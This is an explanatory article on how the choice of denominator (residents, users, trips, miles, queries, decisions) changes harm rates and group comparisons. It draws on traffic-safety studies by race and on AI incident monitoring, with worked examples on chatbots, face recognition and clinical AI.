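# Choosing exposure denominators when measuring how AI harms fall across groups

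## Counts, rates and exposure

A count of harms is a number of bad events, such as crashes, wrongful arrests or dangerous answers from a chatbot. To turn the count into a harm rate, a researcher divides it by a denominator, which is some measure of how many chances those events had to happen. Researchers need a denominator to tell whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms some groups more than others, because groups differ in size and in how much contact they have with the system. Most of the methods come from road safety research and from epidemiology, the study of disease and injury in populations.

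CDC's *Lesson 1*, the opening lesson of a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reduces the epidemiologist's routine to counting cases, dividing by "an appropriate denominator" and comparing the rates. In its example, Pennsylvania had 140,660 births in 2003 and neighbouring Delaware had 11,264, yet Delaware had the higher birth rate, 13.8 per 1,000 against 11.4. The textbook gives the denominator as women aged 15 to 44, which can't be right, because Pennsylvania's births and rate imply a denominator of 12.3 million, roughly the state's whole population. The comparison still holds because both rates use the same kind of denominator, but a reader who trusted the label would think Pennsylvanian women had about a fifth as many babies as they did.

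A group's share of the harms has the same defect as a count. The University of Washington's *Measures of Association*, a teaching chapter, works through a chickenpox outbreak at a school where 18 of the 21 children who fell ill had had the vaccine. Someone who looked only at the sick children might well doubt the vaccine. But 152 of the 159 children had had it, and 11.8% of them caught chickenpox, against three of the seven who had not, or 42.9%. Divide 11.8 by 42.9 and the result is 0.28: the vaccinated children ran about a quarter of the risk. (Seven is a small group. One case fewer among them would have moved the figure to 0.41.)

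A rate ratio is one group's rate divided by another's, and a ratio of 1 means no gap. Epidemiologists use the term more strictly. According to *Definitions and Concepts*, a chapter on pedestrian and cyclist safety from the US Federal Highway Administration, they call it a risk ratio when the denominator is a number of people and a rate ratio when it is an amount of time at risk. Both are calculated the same way, and both measure the size of a gap between two groups without identifying its cause.

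### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to happen. Traffic researchers have broadly agreed on this definition since the 1970s, and FHWA summarizes exposure as a measure of the number of potential opportunities for a crash. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) apply almost the same definition to AI in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

Opportunities for harm can be hard to count, and the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer called exposure "an elusive and controversial concept". Researchers have asked whether a pedestrian is exposed while walking on a pavement well away from cars, or while crossing an empty street. In practice, most use whatever they can measure. FHWA's list of measures includes the census population of an area, trips, person-hours, person-miles (one person travelling one mile, so two people in a car for one mile make two),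 and the square root of the product of the pedestrian and vehicle counts. All of these are attempts to measure the same quantity.

Epidemiologists often use "exposure" to mean a suspected cause, such as riding without a helmet, and their denominator is the people or the time at risk. The traffic sense of the word is the one that matters for choosing denominators.

Suppose a city housing office gives its 50,000 tenants a chatbot that answers questions about rent and repairs. In the first year, 10,000 tenants ask it 200,000 questions, and 100 of its answers contain errors that cost the tenant money. In the second year, 20,000 tenants ask 400,000 questions, and 200 answers contain such errors. Harms and use both doubled, so the rate of harm stayed at 1 per 2,000 questions.

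The harms in the example can be divided by three different denominators. A per-capita rate divides them by all members of the group, whether or not they ever encounter the system, and it rises from 2 harms per 1,000 tenants in the first year to 4 in the second. A per-user rate divides them by the members who use the system or are subject to it without having chosen it, and it is 10 per 1,000 users in both years. A per-use rate divides them by single events, such as trips, queries, decisions or face scans, and here it stays at 0.5 per 1,000 questions. All three rates are correct. Tenants as a group are losing money twice as often, although the chatbot is no more harmful per user or per question.

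### Denominators on the road, and their AI counterparts

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, divides the same count of deaths by several denominators. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, or 11.54 per 100,000 residents, 16.37 per 100,000 licensed drivers, 12.69 per 100,000 registered vehicles and 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. Others divide by trips or by time. The British study *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* mainly uses deaths per million hours of travel, a sensible choice for comparing walkers with drivers, who cover very different distances in an hour.

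Each of the main traffic denominators has a rough counterpart for AI systems.

| Road deaths per | AI harms per | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|
| resident | resident, or member of the group | per-capita |
| licensed driver | user, or person subject to the system | per-user |
| trip | conversation or decision | per-use |
| mile | query or message | per-use |
| hour of travel | hour of use | per hour |

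The matches are approximate, but the reasons for moving down the table apply to both. Conversations and trips vary in length, and longer ones offer more chances for something to go wrong, so an analyst might prefer to count messages or miles.

The choice of denominator changes the measured trend even for a single population. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that the US crash death rate has fallen 44% per resident and 64% per mile since 1975. The two rates can also differ sharply over short periods. Between 2019 and 2020, Americans drove 11% fewer miles, and by NHTSA's figures deaths per resident rose about 6% while deaths per mile rose about 21%.

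OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. These are signs of distress and do not show that ChatGPT caused harm. The per-user figure is seven times the per-message figure, and a journalist could honestly report either.

Choosing a denominator is harder for hospitals. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers dividing adverse events by the number of outputs an AI model produces, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or the number of patient encounters in which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so the same injuries would give a much lower rate per output than per encounter. Santoro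 adds that even an accurate rate per decision could not show that the AI caused the injuries, because that requires a comparison with care that clinicians give without AI.

Companies and regulators know how many miles self-driving cars travel, so Santoro also thinks these cars are the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist. But comparing groups of pedestrians would require the pedestrians' own exposure, and road researchers still disagree about how to count walking on the pavement.

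### Why incident counts are not rates

For most other AI systems, the public record lists events but gives no measure of exposure to divide them by. The two best-known lists are the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from news stories and other documents that contributors send in, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which uses language models to sift news articles. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Part of the difference arises because the OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an event that is covered over several months can enter the list several times.

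The totals are climbing. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. One of the database's editors, Daniel Atherton, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer attention from the media. Mengesha and colleagues name three things that a raw count mixes together, and one can write them as a product:

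recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

A count of reported AI harms doubles if systems fail twice as often, if twice as many people use them, or if reporters cover twice the share of failures. A reader who has only the count can't tell which of these happened.

For comparisons between groups, the reporting share may be the worst of the three because it also differs between groups. Before a harm enters one of these databases, someone has to notice it, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who publishes it. The database's own sources then have to pick it up. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims to get through most often. As an example of a harm that doesn't get through, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes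 in a country where English is not the main language. Its owner eventually replaces it before anyone has identified the pattern, so a tally by group would count those residents as unharmed.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, so its records can be used to check an incident database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database's monthly count of self-driving incidents with the state's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in step and 0 that they have no linear relation. The mileage data also make it possible to calculate a rate. In the years with mileage data, the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per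 million miles drifted down. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents reflected growth in driving rather than growth in danger. The decline in the rate is weak evidence that the cars became safer, since chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong more than a quarter of the time if there were no real trend (p = 0.274).

Mengesha and colleagues give a case much like the housing office's. Their framework starts from a precise question, in this case: when American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations does the chatbot encourage them or fail to discourage them? They estimate that there were 4 million of these support conversations in 2024, with 2.4 million bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, with 4 million bad responses. Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so the rate fell from 60% of conversations to about a third.

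These numbers are rough. The researchers apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured its models' responses on conversations it describes as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations. After allowing for error in each estimate, the researchers found a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen as use grew, a 10% chance that it had risen, and a 31% chance that any change was too small to call either way.

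On the same estimates, though, 1.6 million more conversations went badly in the second year than in the first, even as the rate fell. A crisis line deciding how many counsellors to hire needs that count rather than the rate. CDC likewise accepts counts for planning, such as when health officials decide how many isolation units or vaccine doses to have ready.

### When groups differ in exposure

When groups differ in exposure, their ranking can depend on the denominator. NHTSA's figures for 2024 on types of vehicle are an example. Light trucks are mostly pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles.

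| Vehicle | Number in fatal crashes | Per 100,000 registered vehicles | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light trucks | 25,052 | 13.61 | 1.32 |
| Passenger cars | 17,153 | 17.37 | 1.68 |
| Motorcycles | 6,366 | 68.74 | 28.62 |
| Large trucks | 5,218 | 32.45 | 1.58 |

Light trucks have the highest count but the lowest rates, both per vehicle and per mile. Motorcycles have by far the highest rate on either measure, so the choice of denominator hardly matters for them. But large trucks have nearly twice the fatal-crash rate of cars per vehicle and a slightly lower rate per mile. The two rates imply that the average large truck covers about 20,500 miles a year and the average car about 10,300, and this difference in exposure accounts for the whole reversal.

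The ranking of groups of people can also reverse when the denominator changes. For example, the housing office's older tenants might seldom use the chatbot but often get a harmful answer when they do, while younger tenants use it every day and are rarely harmed. The older group could then easily have a lower rate of harm per tenant but a higher rate per question, so which group the chatbot harms more depends on the denominator. Traffic researchers met this problem long ago, when they began to compare groups of people instead of types of vehicle.

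## How traffic studies compare groups, and what changes when they count miles

Researchers who compare road deaths between American racial and ethnic groups usually divide by residents, because the census counts residents and nobody counts a group's miles directly. But the groups travel very different distances. Raifman and Choma (2022), in *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*, estimated how far each group walked, cycled and rode in cars, and divided deaths by those miles. They found that Black Americans died while cycling at 4.5 times the rate of white Americans per mile cycled, compared with about 1.2 times the rate per resident.

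### From a count of deaths to deaths per mile

The deaths come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, NHTSA's census of people killed in crashes on public roads. Each victim's race and ethnicity come from the death certificate. Raifman and Choma counted the pedestrians, cyclists, and occupants of cars and light trucks who died from 2016 to 2018, and averaged the yearly counts because a single year's count can be unusually high or low.

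The miles come from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey. Members of each household recorded every trip they made on one assigned day, and the survey's staff measured each trip as the shortest route between its start and end. Each trip is weighted so that the sample's travel adds up to the whole country's. Raifman and Choma began with 889,320 trips and dropped 3.7% of them, nearly all because the traveller had given more than one race or none. They also dropped walks of more than 30 miles as probable errors. They then added up the miles for each group and each mode of travel, and divided deaths per year by miles per year.

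For cycling, the deaths and miles behind the published rates can be worked out. In an average year, about 118 Black cyclists and 474 white cyclists died, while Black Americans cycled about 350 million miles and white Americans about 6.3 billion. Four times as many white cyclists died, but they rode 18 times as far, so the rates were 33.71 deaths per 100 million miles for Black Americans and 7.53 for white Americans.

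The gap between Black and white Americans was narrower for walking, at 40.92 deaths per 100 million miles against 18.77, a ratio of 2.2. In cars and light trucks, no group's rate was above about 1.2 per 100 million person-miles, and the Black rate was 1.8 times the white rate. Hispanic Americans also had higher rates than white Americans for walking and cycling, by smaller margins. Asian Americans had lower rates than white Americans for all three modes of travel. This was also true for walking and car travel after dark, and in metropolitan areas of more than a million people.

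The cycling figure for Black Americans is the least certain of these. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21.84 to 73.83, because few Black cyclists took part in the survey and their total mileage could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 million to 530 million. The interval is lopsided because mileage is the denominator, so if the true mileage is less than half the estimate, the rate more than doubles. Even the bottom of the interval is 2.9 times the white rate, so there is little doubt that a gap per mile exists, but its size is uncertain.

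### From miles back to residents

A rate per resident is a rate per mile multiplied by the distance that the average resident travels:

deaths per resident = deaths per mile × miles per resident

Raifman and Choma estimated that the average Black American cycled 8.6 miles a year, the average Hispanic American 17, the average Asian American 22 and the average white American 33. At 33.71 deaths per 100 million miles, 8.6 miles per person comes to 0.29 deaths a year per 100,000 Black residents. At 7.53 deaths per 100 million miles, 33 miles per person comes to 0.25 per 100,000 white residents, so the Black death rate per resident is about 1.2 times the white rate.

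The Governors Highway Safety Association's *An Analysis of Traffic Fatalities by Race and Ethnicity* (2021) had already found nearly the same ratio by dividing deaths directly by population. Over the five years from 2015 to 2019, 1.5 Black cyclists and 1.2 white cyclists died per 100,000 residents of each group, a ratio of 1.25. The two results differ slightly because the years and population estimates differ and the published rates are rounded.

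The ratios multiply just as the rates do. Each row of the table compares Black with white Americans, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| | Deaths per mile | Miles per resident | Deaths per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 4.5 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Walking | 2.2 | 0.88 | 1.9 |
| Walking after dark | 3.4 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| Car or light truck | 1.8 | 0.64 | 1.2 |

Changing the denominator from miles to residents nearly erases the gap for cycling and cars. It barely changes the gap for walking, since the average Black American walked 72 miles a year and the average white American 82. Before debating denominators, an analyst can quickly check how much the choice matters by comparing the groups' exposure per head. If it is about the same, the choice matters little, but if one group has four times the exposure of the other, the choice changes the ratio between their rates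 by a factor of four.

The same arithmetic can reveal a gap that a per-resident comparison hides. In GHSA's figures, Hispanic and white Americans both had 1.2 cycling deaths per 100,000 residents. Hispanic Americans cycled about half as far, so their rate per mile must have been nearly twice as high. A separate calculation for NHTSA supports this. In *Evaluating Disparities in Traffic Fatalities by Race, Ethnicity, and Income*, Glassbrenner, Herbert and colleagues (2022) divided 2017 deaths by the same survey's miles and got 12.90 cycling deaths per 100 million miles for Hispanic Americans and 7.02 for white Americans.

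The same conversion works outside traffic studies. Suppose the housing office with the chatbot found that harmful answers were 4.5 times as common per question among its older tenants, but that each older tenant asked a quarter as many questions as a younger one. Older tenants would then receive only about 1.1 times as many harmful answers per person as younger tenants.

The per-resident ratio is also much more reliable than the per-mile ratio because it needs only deaths and population. Even if we calculate it by multiplying deaths per mile by miles per resident, any error in the survey's mileage cancels out, but the whole error remains in the per-mile ratio. If Black Americans actually cycled 13 miles a year, the upper end of the interval for that estimate, the per-mile ratio would fall from 4.5 to about 3, while the per-resident ratio would stay at 1.2.

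The researchers' universities announced the paper under the title *Racial disparities in traffic fatalities much wider than previously known* (2022). The title fairly describes deaths per mile, but the gap widened because of new information on how little Black Americans cycle, not because the study found more deaths. In the same press release, Choma said that each time a Black American cycles a mile, the risk of death is 4.5 times a white American's. That claim is stronger than the data allow, because the figure is an average over all the miles each group rode, on different roads and at different hours, and may not hold for two people riding the same street. Part of the difference may also reflect low-exposure bias, the tendency of people who travel little to show high rates per mile.

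Raifman and Choma think the per-mile rate measures disparity more accurately than the per-resident rate, but they would keep both. If road agencies closed only the per-resident gap, Black cyclists could still face greater risk on every mile. Closing only the per-mile gap would leave a difference in how far people travel, which could be a sign of worse access to transport. The per-mile rate also leaves out people who give up cycling because nearby roads frighten them, since they add no miles and no deaths.

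### When the ranking reverses

In those comparisons the denominator changed the size of the gap but left Black Americans with the higher rate. Baker and colleagues (1998), in *Motor vehicle occupant deaths among Hispanic and black children and teenagers*, had already found a case in which the order flipped. They took deaths of young people in vehicles from 1989 to 1993 and divided them first by population from the 1990 census and then by miles from a 1990 travel survey, an ancestor of the one that Raifman and Choma used. (Raifman and Choma present theirs as the first national analysis by race to allow for differences in travel, which overlooks this one.)

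Among teenagers aged 13 to 19, white teenagers had the highest death rate per 100,000 people. They had the lowest rate per billion vehicle-miles, at 30 deaths, compared with 34 for Black teenagers and 45 for Hispanic teenagers. If road-safety money went to the group with the highest death rate, it would go to white teenagers when deaths are counted per person and to Hispanic teenagers when they are counted per mile.

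Both can be true only if white teenagers travelled, on average, more than 1.5 times as far as Hispanic teenagers (45 divided by 30) and more than 1.13 times as far as Black teenagers. Neither difference seems implausible at an age when some people have a car and others don't.

For children aged 5 to 12 there was no reversal, because the groups' rates per 100,000 children differed little. Baker and colleagues call the differences unremarkable. Per billion vehicle-miles, the rates were 14 for Black children, 8 for Hispanic children and 5 for white children, so the per-person rates alone would have hidden a nearly threefold gap between Black and white children.

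Across all ages and all ways of travelling by land, the picture is calmer. Glassbrenner and colleagues compared six groups both ways.

| Group | Deaths per 100,000 residents, 2018 | Deaths per 100 million person-miles, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 24.75 | 3.14 |
| Black | 13.47 | 1.70 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 13.31 | 0.69 |
| White | 10.92 | 1.04 |
| Hispanic | 9.44 | 1.04 |
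| Asian | 3.00 | 0.39 |

They write that counting miles "didn't change the picture much", which is true for most of the table. American Indians and Alaska Natives have the highest rates and Asian Americans the lowest, both per resident and per mile. The exceptions are Hispanic Americans and Pacific Islanders. Compared with white Americans, Hispanic Americans have a rate 14% lower per resident but level per mile, and Pacific Islanders have a rate 22% higher per resident but 34% lower per mile.

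The Pacific Islander reversal probably isn't real. The per-mile rate uses 47 deaths in 2017, while the per-resident rate uses 78 deaths in 2018. The 47 excludes children under five and people in large trucks, but they are unlikely to account for much of the difference. Dividing the 78 deaths by the same miles gives a rate of 1.15, which is again above the white rate. A small group's ranking can change because an analyst changed the year as well as the denominator.

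Hispanic and white Americans remain tied after that check, but their rates differ by means of travel. Hispanic Americans had a slightly lower rate than white Americans in passenger vehicles (0.69 against 0.72), a slightly higher one on foot, and a much higher one on bicycles. A single rate for all travel averages these, weighted by how far each group travels by each means.

Misclassified race is a particular problem in traffic death rates for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Deaths are sorted by the race someone else recorded on the death certificate, while population and miles are sorted by the race people report for themselves. Glassbrenner and colleagues cite research in which the two disagreed for 33% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, compared with almost no Black or white Americans. The mismatch affects per-person and per-mile rates equally, so a better mileage survey wouldn't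 fix it.

### Trips, minutes and miles

People remember how many trips they made more reliably than how far they went, so some researchers counted trips before the 2017 survey began measuring routes by computer. Braver's *Race, Hispanic origin, and socioeconomic status* (2003) compared death rates per trip in passenger vehicles in 1995 among people aged 25 to 64. Black men died at 1.48 times the rate of white men, and Hispanic men at 1.26 times. Hispanic women had no higher rate than white women.

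Education made a larger difference than race. Men who had not finished high school died at 3.52 times the rate of better-educated men, and the figure for women was 2.79. White people without a high school diploma had the highest rates of all. Education largely explained the extra risk for Hispanic men, which disappeared when Braver adjusted for it, but Black men and women still had higher rates than white men and women. Even with a better denominator, researchers still need to look at what else differs between the groups.

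Deaths per trip equal deaths per mile multiplied by miles per trip, so a per-trip rate depends on trip length. If two groups make trips of about the same length, the ratio between their death rates is about the same whether we divide by trips or by miles. But a group that makes longer trips because it lives further from work will have a higher death rate per trip, even if its death rate per mile is the same.

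Trips are a poor denominator for walking and cycling. In *Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Rates by Mode of Travel, United States* (2007), Beck, Dellinger and O'Neil divided deaths from 1999 to 2003 by the number of trips because they distrusted self-reported distances. The danger looks very different in their figures than in Glassbrenner and colleagues' per-mile rates for 2017.

| | Deaths per 100 million trips | Deaths per 100 million miles |
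|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 9.2 | 0.78 |
| Walking | 13.7 | 17.80 |
| Cycling | 21.0 | 9.45 |

Walking is 1.5 times as deadly as going by car per trip and 23 times as deadly per mile. Cycling is 2.3 times as deadly as going by car per trip and 12 times as deadly per mile, so it is deadlier than walking per trip but less deadly per mile.

Dividing the first column by the second gives the trip lengths that would make the two consistent: about 12 miles by car, 2.2 by bicycle and 0.8 on foot. These distances are believable but rough, because the two columns are more than a decade apart. Counting trips treats a walk to the corner shop and a 12-mile drive as equal exposure to the risk of death. Raifman and Choma preferred miles for this reason, citing earlier work in Wisconsin.

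The English study *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles* argues that distance also has a weakness as a denominator, because it compares long car journeys with much shorter ones on foot or by bicycle. Its preferred measure is time, since the average cycling trip and the average driving trip in England take about equally long. But data on time depend mostly on what travellers remember and choose to report, and the researchers ended up calculating rates with both time and traffic counts.

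In *Revisiting exposure*, McAndrews, Beyer and colleagues (2013) calculated injury risk in Wisconsin per person-trip, per person-minute and per person-mile. They linked hospital and police records of injuries from 2001 to 2009, added the deaths from the federal census, and took the travel figures from a survey of the state's residents. Pedestrians and cyclists had a moderately higher risk of injury than people in motor vehicles, and a much higher risk when the denominator was distance.

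McAndrews and colleagues found that Black and American Indian travellers had a higher risk of injury than white travellers on all three of their measures, after adjusting for sex and mode of travel. They did not adjust for income or education, and Braver's results suggest that doing so would have narrowed some of the gaps.

All three measures are amounts of travel, so they all account for some groups travelling less. Their similar results therefore don't show that the denominator is unimportant when comparing groups. The large changes in Raifman and Choma's figures and in Baker's came from replacing a count of people with an amount of travel. By analogy, switching from harms per user to harms per conversation can greatly change a comparison between groups of an AI system's users, while switching from harms per conversation to harms per message may change little if the groups' conversations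 are about the same length.

### What newer studies divide by

More than twenty years after Baker's paper, several researchers still divide by residents, mainly because the travel survey takes place only every several years. *Disparities by Race or Ethnic Origin*, a page of charts from the American non-profit National Safety Council, still uses 2017 mileage. The Council explains there that it can't produce mileage-based rates by group for each year because nobody publishes yearly mileage. Raifman and Choma accept the point and consider per-resident rates useful for tracking progress from year to year.

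In *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities by race and ethnicity*, Chavez Orellana, Witcher and Perez (2024) needed a yearly series from 2010 to 2021 and divided deaths by population, counting only people aged 15 and over for the driver rate. Black drivers died at a rate of 7.66 per 100,000, 7% higher than the rate of 7.14 for white drivers. This gap is much smaller than the 1.8-fold gap per mile in cars, probably in large part because Black Americans drive less.

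The same doubt applies to the newest work on teenagers. *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens* (Rose, Alshaikh and colleagues, 2026) counts 22,997 deaths, including those of pedestrians, among people aged 15 to 19 between 2015 and 2023, and divides each group's deaths by the number of teenagers in that group.

| Deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 to 19 | Black | White | Hispanic |
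|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 13.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Teenagers who died while driving | 5.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Black teenagers died in traffic crashes slightly more often than white teenagers, but less often as drivers. About 44% of the Black teenagers who died were driving, compared with 61% of the white teenagers.

Both rows divide by all teenagers, so the second row's denominator includes many who never drive. Rose and colleagues say that this assumes equal driving in every group, which is unlikely. They cite a survey in which 37% of Black teenagers and 67% of white ones had got a licence before they turned 18. If those shares stood for the proportion of each group that drives, the rates per driver would be about 15.7 for Black teenagers and 10.7 for white ones, and the order would reverse, much as it did in Baker's data. These figures are rough, because the licence survey dates from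 2012 and many people get a licence at 18 or 19. But a modest difference in driving would be enough to cancel the gap between 5.8 and 7.2, and the difference in licences is much larger than that. Rose and colleagues suggest that the low rate for Black teenage drivers may reflect fewer chances to drive rather than safer driving.

Another recent study, *Improving the Denominator of Safety Rankings for Bicyclist and Pedestrian Safety* (Linehan, Nelson and Cohen, 2026), tries to count miles. It ranks California's 15 largest cities by how many more crashes each had in 2020 than would be expected from its miles of walking or cycling. Compared with the state's existing ranking, which doesn't account for how much people walk or cycle, Chula Vista and Irvine came out much less safe and San Diego safer. Cities with a larger share of Hispanic residents often dropped in the safety ranking. The study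 doesn't show whether Hispanic residents themselves were at greater risk, because it compares cities and the researchers had too little data to estimate miles for each ethnic group.

The mileage estimates have a more basic problem. Linehan and colleagues multiplied the number of residents of each age, sex and type of neighbourhood by an average daily distance from the 2017 travel survey. For cycling, the average for a suburban man aged 30 to 49 is 6.56 miles a day, or about 2,400 miles a year, whereas Raifman and Choma estimated 33 miles a year for the average white American. The survey averages must come only from people who cycled on the day of the survey, so the calculation treats every resident as a cyclist. The resulting totals are closer to a population count than to a measure of cycling. They hardly reflect the difference between San Francisco, where 3.7% of workers cycle to work,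 and Bakersfield, where 0.3% do.

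## Matching the denominator to the question

Exposure data are scarce, which can lead analysts to divide by whatever figures exist. Linehan and colleagues wanted to rank California's cities by danger per mile, but their data gave them something closer to danger per resident. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, call "beginning with available data rather than with the decision" a recurring mistake in AI evaluation. They treat exposure as part of what an evaluation sets out to measure, so the analyst has to define it before dividing rather than add it later as a correction.

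California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars drove and how often the self-driving system disengaged, usually because a human driver took over. Dividing disengagements by distance doesn't give a fair ranking of the companies, because they chose their own routes and testing strategies, and a driver has fewer reasons to take over on quiet suburban streets than in a city centre. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

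The remedy is to write down the question before choosing a denominator. The National Research Council's *Key Transportation Indicators* (2002), which summarizes an American workshop on transport statistics, advises people choosing a safety indicator to decide first who will read it and what they should learn from it. Most questions about harm to groups fall into one of four types.

| Question | Denominator | Example of a rate |
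|---|---|---|
| Which group carries the most harm? | All residents, or all members of the group | Wrongful arrests per 100,000 residents |
| How risky is the system for someone who uses it or is subject to it? | Users over a stated time | Harmful answers per 1,000 people who used a chatbot this year |
| Does the system fail one group more often each time? | Uses or decisions | Wrong rejections per 1,000 job applications |
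| Whom does the system harm without their using it? | Encounters with bystanders | Pedestrians injured per million times a self-driving car passes one |

A per-user rate means little without its time period. Suppose a system has 1,000 users and causes 10 harms each month, a monthly rate of 1 per 100 users. If the same 1,000 people come back every month, the yearly rate is 12 per 100. If new people replace them each month, 12,000 people use the system over the year and the yearly rate is still 1 per 100. Two groups could therefore have the same monthly rate but yearly rates that differ twelvefold, only because one group keeps coming back.

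Some figures look like measures of exposure but fit none of the four questions. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, use software to track job applicants. To learn whether such software wrongly rejects women more often than men, we would need to know how many applications from each group it screened. Nobody has those numbers, because employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening and vendors don't report application volumes.

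Bystanders, the people a system can harm without their using it, are the hardest group to find a denominator for. The English study *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles* covers bystanders to cycling, and one of its two denominators is an estimate of traffic volume. Dividing injuries by the amount of cycling shows how dangerous a given amount of cycling is to pedestrians. It doesn't show whether older pedestrians are at more risk than younger ones, because that depends on how often each group encounters bicycles.

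The same difficulty arises with deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of real people. Abraham and colleagues built a denominator for them by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular software projects, with older stars weighted less. They can use this to test whether harmful deepfakes are increasing faster than the tools for making them, but not to find out which groups deepfakes harm most, because the people giving stars are not the people in the images.

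### Writing the question in SORT form

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for writing these questions, called SORT after its four parts: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, the risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the period of observation. The subject and the opportunity together define the denominator. The subject need not be a person. To estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people in distress, they used conversations as the subject.

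Mengesha and colleagues took the idea for SORT from PICO, a form that doctors use to turn a clinical problem into a question that research can answer. PICO stands for patient or problem, intervention, comparison and outcome. SORT has no slot for a comparison because they compare one period with the next, not one group with another. To compare groups, an analyst can write the question once for each group, changing only the subject.

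One of their questions concerns wrongful arrests after a mistake by face recognition software, which compares a suspect's photograph with a database and returns likely matches. The same harm fits at least three SORT questions. Suppose a city has 100,000 Black adults and 400,000 white adults. In one year, its police run 1,000 searches for Black suspects and 2,000 for white suspects. They arrest 200 people from each group based on a match, and four of the 200 in each group are the wrong person.

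| SORT question | Black adults | White adults | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among adults that live in the city, how many do the police wrongly arrest after a false match per year? | 4 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 4 |
| Among searches that the police run, how many end in the arrest of the wrong person per year? | 4 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 2 |
| Among people that the police arrest on a face recognition lead, how many are the wrong person per year? | 2 per 100 | 2 per 100 | 1 |

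The same eight wrongful arrests show a fourfold gap per adult, a twofold gap per search and no gap per arrest. An arrest is equally likely to be a mistake in either group, so an official who trains officers to check a match before making an arrest would see no disparity to correct. The disparity arises earlier, because the police ran twice as many searches per Black adult as per white adult and turned one in five searches for Black suspects into an arrest, compared with one in ten for white suspects.

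Mengesha and colleagues ask the question about arrests but find that they can't answer it. The 2024 reports in the AI Incident Database cover between 15 and 71 wrongful arrests, which they treat as a minimum because many cases never reach the press or a court. They have no estimate of the true number of wrongful arrests, and no figure for how many arrests began with a face recognition lead. They use the share of American jurisdictions whose police have the technology instead of the number of arrests, and put that share at about 27% in 2024 and 32% in 2025. This measure doesn't match the question, because a police force that uses the software once a year counts as much as one that uses it every day. They sensibly decline to say whether the harm per arrest is rising or falling.

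Scams that use deepfakes present a similar choice of denominator. The number of American adults who use the internet, 249 million, is easier to obtain than the number of people whom scammers approach. But the number of internet users has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it would just reproduce the trend in the raw count. For fraud with cloned voices, Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even a crude estimate of the number of people targeted would be more useful.

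A question can also be too narrow. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is a suicide that a chatbot assisted, an incident database will yield few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died in the same way or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues suggest considering a looser question when the ratio of partial to full matches is high.

### Three denominators for clinical AI

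The three denominators that Santoro considers for AI in hospitals also answer three different questions. He writes that each "implies a different theory of where responsibility lies" but doesn't state the theories, though they are easy to infer. Suppose AI systems run during 10,000 hospital stays in a year. They produce 2 million outputs, clinicians respond to 20,000 of their recommendations, and 40 patients suffer injuries that reviewers trace to AI.

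| Denominator | Injuries | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Every model output | 20 per million | The company that built the model |
| Every AI-assisted decision | 2 per 1,000 | The clinician, and whoever designed the way recommendations reach clinicians |
| Every patient encounter with AI running | 4 per 1,000 | The hospital that chose to install the systems |

Dividing by outputs treats the model as a product with a failure rate, which suits a regulator who wants to hold its developer to account. But current hospital records can't show which outputs contributed to an injury. The rate is also easy to improve without helping anyone. If the developer had the software update every patient's risk score twice as often, the number of outputs would double and the rate would halve, even though the same 40 patients were injured.

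Dividing harms by AI-assisted decisions ties the rate to the moments when AI shapes care. Hospitals could count those decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most don't yet. This denominator leaves out harms that occur when a system fails to give a warning. If it misses an infection, for example, there is no AI-assisted decision to link the injury to. If the system misses infections more often in one group, that group could even appear safer per decision.

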